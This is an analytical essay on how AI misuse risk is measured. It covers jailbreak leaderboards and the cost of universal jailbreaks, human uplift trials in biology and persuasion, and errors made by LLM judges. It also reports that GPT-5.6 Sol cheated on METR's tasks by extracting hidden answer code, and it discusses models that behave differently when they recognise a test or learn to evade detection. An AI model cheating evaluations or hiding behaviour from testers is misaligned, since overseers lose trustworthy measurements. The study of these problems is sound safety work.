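Newer models weren't always safer. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore seems to overstate the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information "across every domain we tested". The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that reaches the threshold in at least one domain.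 The cost for cyber alone was $24.

The automated grader probably made all the models look somewhat safer than they were. Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels for 600 responses and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to be counted. An attack that really worked on 80% would score around 62% and not be counted. The counts of zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have missed a few such attacks. The grader also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

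### What zero successes can rule out

If each attack independently has a probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,500 attacks, the bound is about 0.2%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. At 0.2%, an attacker would need 500 attempts on average to succeed.

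This calculation assumes that FAR.AI drew all 1,500 attacks independently and in the same way, but it drew only 1,000 at random. One person picked the other 500 using the same experience and habits, so those choices weren't independent. Using only the random attacks raises the bound to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if each were equally likely to be drawn, a rate of 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 working attacks.

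The bound also doesn't cover attacks from outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model, because they take far more resources to run. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test therefore omits the attacks that matter most for the two models with perfect results, and FAR.AI doesn't claim that either model is secure.

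### A price instead of a pass mark

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from when GPT-5 was still recent, Davies described two years of testing with most of the leading laboratories. His team at AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although this had become significantly harder. By contrast, two models get a perfect score against FAR.AI's fixed attacks. In both cases, counting passes and failures can't rank the best-protected models, but measuring the effort needed to break them still can.

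The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards depends little on how capable the model is. In Davies's comparison, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributes the progress in resistance to investment in safeguards. A measure of effort is therefore less likely than many safety benchmarks to improve just because models become more capable.

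In its simplest form, the average cost of a first break is:

cost to first break = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt

FAR.AI's calculation is more complicated because it corrects for redundant attacks, but its figures for Grok and Gemini work out to roughly $4 to $5 per random attack. If a developer halves an attacker's chance of success, the price of a successful attack doubles. A pass/fail test with a strong enough attacker might not detect that improvement.

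Many attackers would spend less than the average price, though. At Gemini's rate of 1.8%, half of all attackers would succeed within 38 random attacks, for about $190, and a few would spend more than $800. Publishing the chance of success at several budgets would be useful, because people planning for a threat usually have a budget in mind. The three romance fraudsters with $2,000 a month, for example, could easily afford $278 but would have to save for more than seven months to reach $14,200.

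These prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would need to build it or work by hand, so Timm and colleagues recommend using the dollar figures to compare difficulty, not as real-world prices. The figures cover only the search for a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak can work on many further requests at little extra cost until the developer blocks it. They also leave out the risk of getting caught, which may deter a criminal more than a cost of $278.

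FAR.AI also published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art protections so that no known or easily found version of the tested attacks reliably gets operational help in the five domains. Failing shows that a model lacks protection competitors already provide, though passing doesn't prove that it is secure. The standard is a sensible minimum, but it gives developers little credit for partial progress. Cutting Grok's 448 universal jailbreaks to one would make a jailbreak much harder to find, but the model would still fail.

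### When an attacker can switch models

Because attackers can switch models, the lowest cost of breaking any model that can do the task well enough is what matters. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, an attacker who could manage with Grok 4.5 would still pay about $58. But if only Claude could do the task, the stronger safeguards would protect people from that attacker. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on the models with the most dangerous abilities.

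In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. He thinks developers who use all the available protections can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly. The developer of an open-weight model no longer controls access to it, so it can't ban users, and they can remove any filter.

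FAR.AI's researchers switched models in this way. They used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, to write many of the harmful requests and produce sample answers for the grading criteria. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's answers were good enough for a real attack.

However, FAR.AI points out in its announcement that people who try several models may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff. A strong safeguard can therefore prevent some harm even when a weaker model is available.

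### Repeated attempts at chemical and biological requests

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The tests cover 54 models and use both single-message and longer attacks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards.

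The last two columns below are calculated rather than measured. They show the chance of at least one break in 10 or 50 attempts if every attempt were independent.

| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 10 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

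iAfrica reports that the tracker did find weaker chemical and biological safeguards under sustained pressure. The real rates could be higher or lower than in the table, because repeated attempts are rarely independent.

GPT-6.2 Sol's 3.3% doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding of zero universal jailbreaks for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because a single break is much less than a universal jailbreak. A model can fail on an occasional request even if no one attack works on three quarters of requests.

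### Who pays the testers

AISI is part of the UK government. FAR.AI describes itself as an independent nonprofit, but its announcement of the leaderboard doesn't name its funders, and it has worked with two of the companies it ranked. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them. Those are the two companies whose models had no universal jailbreaks in 2026. Fixing weaknesses is supposed to make models harder to break, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But both companies had already had a chance to learn what FAR.AI tends to find, so their models might do less well against attackers who use different methods.

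Gray Swan's commercial ties are closer. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the company's clients and reports that investors put in $40 million at a $200 million valuation. Co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* explains that the company sells laboratories, among other things, a measurement of how much effort it takes to make a model break its rules.

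Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control, and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model came last on one of the other five, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. That result is mildly reassuring, though it would be more reassuring if someone with no clients in the industry could rerun the private tests.

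### Whether to publish the results

FAR.AI argues that public results let people compare safeguards across companies. Otherwise, each company describes its safeguards in its own terms, usually by comparing them with those of its previous model. Governments could also use a shared standard when they buy AI systems. Kolter hopes Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety.

Attackers could use a public ranking to choose which model to try first, but publishing the attacks themselves would help them much more. Both organisations therefore publish scores and withhold details. FAR.AI removed operational information from its report and gave the companies an unredacted version before release. Governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request that version.

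Li and colleagues went further in 2024 and released 2,912 prompts from their jailbreaks for research. They removed the models' answers and sensitive material, and told the makers of the defences beforehand. They argued that the release added little risk because similar collections already circulated widely. That argument is stronger for old prompts than for a new attack that still works on a leading model.

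Private reporting has its own problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of this. Governments don't always favour openness either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities.

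Publishing rates and prices seems better than keeping them secret. An attacker can spend an evening and less than $100 to find out that Grok 4.5 is easier to break than Claude Fable 5, but a hospital choosing a chatbot or a legislator writing a law can't reasonably be expected to run 1,500 attacks. The case for publishing working prompts is weaker, because an attacker can use them immediately and a buyer doesn't need them.

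## Measuring what people can do with a model's help

A successful jailbreak gives an attacker an answer, but the attacker still has to act on it. Uplift studies measure how much the model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. The result can be the difference between the two groups' success rates, as in the detective novel example, or the rate with the model divided by the rate without it.

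If 12% of people succeed with the model and 4% without it, the uplift is 8 percentage points, or a factor of 3. The difference is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes per 100 people who try. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from MIT researchers, recommends the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks measured in different units, such as a success rate and a quality score.

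Ratios are unstable when few people succeed without help. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a fivefold uplift, but only four more people per 1,000 succeed. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and the MIT paper treats this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. The absence of successes may also be due to chance. Even if 5% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of 20 would have a 36% chance of no successes.

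### What to compare the model with

Suppose 10% of people can do a task with web search, 25% with last year's model, 30% with the new model, and 60% with an expert on call. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over web search but only 5 over last year's model, and people do 30 points worse with it than with an expert on call.

A comparison with web search shows what AI adds in total. A comparison with an older model shows what a new release adds, which matters if attackers already have the older one. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative change. If each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, each increase looks modest, but together they make people about 3.7 times as likely to succeed.

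Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview used older models as a baseline. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the results, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so the apparent gain from Mythos Preview depends considerably on which older model it is compared with.

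Expert help is the relevant comparison when a shortage of experts is what stops an attacker, as in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

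An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The internet group could watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools and any way of asking another person for help. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety classifiers.

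The researchers couldn't ethically have people make a dangerous virus, so they used a proxy task, a safe task that requires similar skills. Participants worked on steps used to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

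Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and weren't allowed to study the subject at home. The time limit matters because the trial can't detect uplift if the limit is so short that everyone fails or so long that everyone succeeds.

Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the staff who measured them against the success criteria didn't know who had produced them. The team later lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, but it didn't yet know which samples came from which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new level to favour either one. The participants did know which group they were in, which may have affected their motivation.

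### What the trial can and can't rule out

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%, which is between 5 fewer and 11 more successes per 100 novices.

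The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

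The model group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. Among all participants, the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly, but this comparison is less reliable. People chose whether to keep coming, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in more than their access to models.

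After seeing how few people had completed the tasks, the researchers combined the evidence from all five. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three.

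A modest benefit is the most plausible reading. The pooled estimate makes an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for the models and novices in this trial, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people attempted the same thing.

The participants' conversations suggest why models that outscore experts on virology questions helped so little. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

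The results may be a poor guide to today's models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. Unlike a real attacker, the participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

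Anthropic's virology trial used a newer model but covered only written protocols, so it can't show whether that model would have made participants more successful in the lab.

### What expert teams said and what they produced

Novices are the wrong participants for testing a threshold about replacing scarce experts. Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 used expert teams and two problems, one about bacteriophages and the other about rare earths. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants on the first problem and 14 of 16 on the second said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

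That is 27 of 32 people, but they were judging something they hadn't tried, and such opinions can be unreliable. In the laboratory trial, where each person worked either with or without models, those with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

The graders' estimate that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model is also a judgement, because nobody timed a similar team working without it. By that estimate, the model made the teams about seven and a half times as fast, if a working day is eight hours and they used all 16 hours. Mythos 5.2 appears to save more time than Opus 5.5 did, although the graders may have been imagining different obstacles or judging more ambitious work.

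The quality scores are closer to a measured outcome because the graders had finished reports to assess. But the feasibility scores were at most 3 out of 10, so a team that saved three weeks may have saved them on a plan that won't work. According to the card, the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant, and there were operational problems with the software around it. If those software problems are easy to fix, the exercise may have understated what the same model could do for an expert.

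thezvi quotes no results from teams working without the model. Without this control group, we can't tell how much the model helped a team that scored 3, because unaided teams might have scored 1 or 3 in the same time. Few people have the right expertise, so a large randomised trial would be difficult. Anthropic could learn more from the same teams by giving each one two problems of similar difficulty and randomly choosing which one it works on with the model and which without. Graders could then score all the reports without knowing which ones involved the model.

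### An outcome that researchers can count

Researchers can't let people make a weapon to see whether they succeed, but they can measure how much people give to charity after a conversation with a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford, the last of which measured donations. Participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, without being told which. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

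A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Compared with that group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much clearer (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

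This is strong evidence that the model was better at getting these people to donate in a text conversation, but weaker evidence about fraud. Giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity is very different from sending $5,000 to someone you've never met, and the victim of a romance scam may talk with the scammer for weeks.

The experiment also compared AI working alone with people working alone, so it didn't measure how much AI helps a person. To measure that, the researchers would have needed canvassers who could use Claude. But in the dating-app case, Claude ran about three in four of the profiles itself, so for a scheme like that, it makes sense to measure how well a model does in a person's place.

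An earlier experiment in the study shows how much the interface can matter. Elite debaters were less persuasive than AI on political issues, even after they practised against it. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for debaters before the coaching. The study disabled copying and pasting so that its human persuaders couldn't use AI-written text. A test of human uplift would need to allow copying and pasting, because a fraudster would paste in the model's replies.

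When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers on donations. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim pays, though someone running an influence campaign might need it to last longer.

### Should uplift be the central measure?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes making harmful capability uplift a core measure of AI safety. It recommends testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributes anything. If the model does just as well alone, lack of skill will no longer hold many people back.

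The paper argues that researchers running safety studies should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than raising a false alarm. It recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. It also says that researchers who find no significant difference should test whether they can rule out an effect of that size before claiming the model is safe.

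By a standard calculation, if 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a trial needs fewer than 60 people per group to reliably detect a fivefold uplift, but more than 500 per group to detect a doubling as reliably. The size of uplift considered dangerous therefore largely determines how expensive the study is. The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift, and its main result rules one out.

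Even the smaller trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, with 153 people attending an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000. A developer could afford that to test for a threat that might kill thousands of people, but it would be hard to justify for every kind of petty fraud.

Speed is a bigger problem. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared almost six months after that work ended. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A trial that began when Mythos 5.1 came out would have produced results too late to inform any of these releases.

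These trials also raise ethical concerns. A trial that succeeds in measuring uplift also teaches participants the skill, and others may learn from its published results where a model is most useful. The laboratory team had biosecurity and national security experts consider the risks of publishing. The persuasion team withheld most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

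Safe proxy tasks reduce the danger but make the results harder to apply. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether performance on one predicts performance on another. It gives an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong prediction, which would still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can check this only between tasks that are safe enough to run, so they would have to assume that the relationship holds for the dangerous one.

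The participants may also differ from real attackers. Paid undergraduates follow the rules, stop when the session ends and have little desire to make a virus. An attacker might work for years, recruit a friend with the missing skill, or give up after a week. Average uplift can also hide a large gain for a few very able people, who may be the most likely to succeed. Recruiting people with different backgrounds would help, but no ethical study can recruit people who intend to use what they learn for an attack. Even a perfect uplift study wouldn't show how many people would adopt the technology or how often they would attempt an attack.

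These are good reasons not to require a full trial before every release, but refusal rates and quiz scores are still poor measures of what people can do with a model. It would be sensible to reserve uplift trials for the most severe threats and for models that seem much more capable than those already tested, and to rely on cheaper tests in between.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Testers would run a new human trial when the predicted uplift passed a limit, and would also do occasional spot checks. But if the benchmarks are saturated, their scores will barely change even if the real uplift grows a lot. Fitting the statistical model also requires uplift results from many AI models on comparable tasks. The laboratory trial can't supply these, because its participants could switch freely between AI models and it produced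 one combined result for all of them.

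## Making scenario results trustworthy and keeping them current

Suppose a developer tests the romance-fraud scenario in 1,000 simulated conversations. Someone has to decide, for each conversation, whether the model gave the fraudster usable help. Few companies can pay experts to read them all, so an LLM judge does most of the grading, and its mistakes affect the result.

### Splitting one judgement into several

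"Was this response safe?" is a hard question to answer consistently. In its guidance for wellbeing tests, Anthropic recommends splitting this kind of judgement into separate dimensions and grading each one pass or fail. For romance fraud, the judge could check whether the model wrote messages under a false identity, suggested how to ask for money, or kept helping after the user revealed the deception.

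In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They gave each prompt its own rubric, with an average of 4.5 items describing specific harms. Each item also listed exceptions, such as a general explanation of a concept. A response counted as unsafe if it matched at least one harm and none of that item's exceptions. The team compared three LLM judges' labels with human labels for 236 responses.

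| Judge | Agreement with people: general instructions | Agreement with people: rubric for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 89.4% |

Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may partly explain why it did best. But the other two judges improved as well, so the benefit wasn't limited to the model that wrote them.

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of responses are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

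κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge in this example gets 0. Human experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. On the professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), two experts had a kappa of 0.589, and three LLM judges had kappas between 0.535 and 0.605 with the experts. A developer that compares its judge with a single expert therefore can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the expert's.

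Graders also need a way to record severity, but using a scale can reduce agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, found that the score for agreement between judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 with pass-or-fail grading to 0.53–0.57 with three levels, which allowed partial credit. Some drop is expected because a third option gives graders another way to disagree.

Testers can keep the simpler grading by having experts assign a severity level to each question before the test. In one example from Li and colleagues about a recreational drug, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant effects with too little warning, while MiniMax-M3 also explained how to make the drug and where to get it. A single safe-or-unsafe label would not show this difference.

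Results for each type of harm are useful for the same reason. Three models in the study had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%.

### Where LLM judges go wrong

Judges can react to style instead of content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that opening a response with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Judges may also favour models from their own family, which is one reason Anthropic suggests grading with a different model from the one being tested.

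A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at identifying explicit harms, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A judge that does well on violent threats may therefore do poorly on a fraudster's polite investment proposal.

Jailbreaks make grading harder because they can produce strange or garbled responses unlike the ones developers used to check the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels to check judges on four open-weight models' responses to several kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy often fell to near chance, and much of the reported success of some attacks came from judges marking harmless responses as harmful. An attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful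 is likely to find a grading mistake, even if the model never gives harmful help.

The people in that study labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary test set. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about how often judges miss harmful responses.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with human experts than before. On medical conversations and another set of dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. None of the data involved misuse, but the news summary result shows why agreement between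 judges can't replace a comparison with people.

### How judge errors distort a rare failure

When real failures are rare, even a judge with small error rates can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose the model gives harmful help in 20 of the 1,000 romance-fraud conversations, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. The judge would flag 18 harmful conversations and 49 acceptable ones, for a measured failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%.

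| | Judge says harmful | Judge says acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Really acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 949 conversations, or 94.9%, but it reports a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Only 27% of the conversations it flags are harmful. If the developer halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to about 5.9%, because most of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

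Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on the judge's sensitivity, which here is the share of harmful conversations it catches, and its specificity, the share of acceptable ones it leaves alone:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%. The correction works perfectly here because we know the judge's error rates exactly. If testers thought the specificity was 96% instead of 95%, they would get 3.1%, and at 94% they would get 0.8%. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, experts would have to label about 1,800 acceptable conversations.

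It would take much less work to have people read the 67 flagged conversations. They would find the 18 real failures, which would show that the failure rate is at least 1.8%. Testers should also check a random sample of the other 933, but those contain only two failures, so a sample of 200 would probably include neither.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. One judge's combined score, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models' results in the same way ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge it checked on last year's model is equally accurate on the new one.

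### How many scenarios are enough

Even with perfect grading, luck in the choice of scenarios affects the result. For a failure rate p measured on n independent scenarios, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 5% failure rate, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points with 100 scenarios and about ±1.4 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many scenarios. The formula is only approximate for small counts, and if 5 of 100 scenarios fail, a more exact calculation gives a range of 1.6% to 11.3% for the true rate.

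Anthropic suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 distinct items for single-message tests and at least 100 for complex tests with several turns. But if graders give each conversation one pass or fail, results from 100 conversations are no more precise than results from 100 single messages.

Anthropic wrote the guidance for wellbeing tests, and 100 items may be too few for severe misuse. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 scenarios if they are independent. That risk may be acceptable for petty fraud, but not for help with a weapon.

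Running the same scenario many times is not a substitute for writing more of them. Suppose testers write 20 romance-fraud scenarios and run each 50 times, for a total of 1,000 conversations. If the model sees through one cover story, it will probably do so in most of that story's 50 runs. The effective number of independent conversations is:

n_eff = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of conversations, k is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are across runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than outcomes from different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way.

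| ρ | Effective number of conversations | Margin at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 169 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 39 | ±6.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | ±9.6 points |

The larger margins are rough, since a failure rate can't be negative, but they show how little testers may learn about fraud in general from 1,000 conversations. Slightly reworded copies of a scenario have the same problem. Testers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random, each with all its runs, and recalculating the failure rate. Han and Kim did this with whole articles and conversations.

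Repeated runs still help measure how consistently a model behaves in one scenario, which matters when an attacker can try again. But testers need to report the number of scenarios and the number of runs separately.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 40% of test conversations and gives harmful help in 1% of those and 6% of the rest. The measured rate would be 4%, but real fraudsters would get help 6% of the time if the model never mistook their conversations for tests.

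Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous. It may comply because it concludes that nobody could get hurt, much as the model in the incident at Irregular apparently attacked a real website because it treated the site as part of an exercise. On a capability test, a model that recognises the test might hold back and get a falsely reassuring low score.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". It didn't report how often this happened or how much it changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can use the finding to correct a score. Testers could learn more by putting the same request in some versions of a scenario that look like ordinary use and others that are obviously artificial. A large difference in failure rates would suggest that the model behaves differently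 when it recognises a test, although no difference might mean that it recognised both kinds as tests.

A lack of visible misbehaviour also doesn't prove that a model is safe. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's undesirable behaviour was open enough to detect. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of such behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

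### Cheating and METR's three readings

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

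METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's attempts were the same in all three calculations, but the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

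METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

How to score a shortcut in a misuse test depends on whether it would work outside the test. If an agent breaks into a company's network through a real weakness that the testers overlooked, it has shown an ability that a criminal could use. If it reads the answer in the grader's files, it hasn't, because a real company's network has no such files. But the agent might have succeeded without cheating, so counting that attempt as a failure can understate what it can do.

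Testers should choose the rule before they see the results and publish the number of affected attempts. They could also fix the bug and rerun those tasks. They should check the instructions too, since METR thinks the exact wording can influence how often a model cheats.

### Weak elicitation

The format of a test can hide a model's ability even when the model is trying. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test where the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, later had them select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have saturated and so could no longer show the difference between the models.

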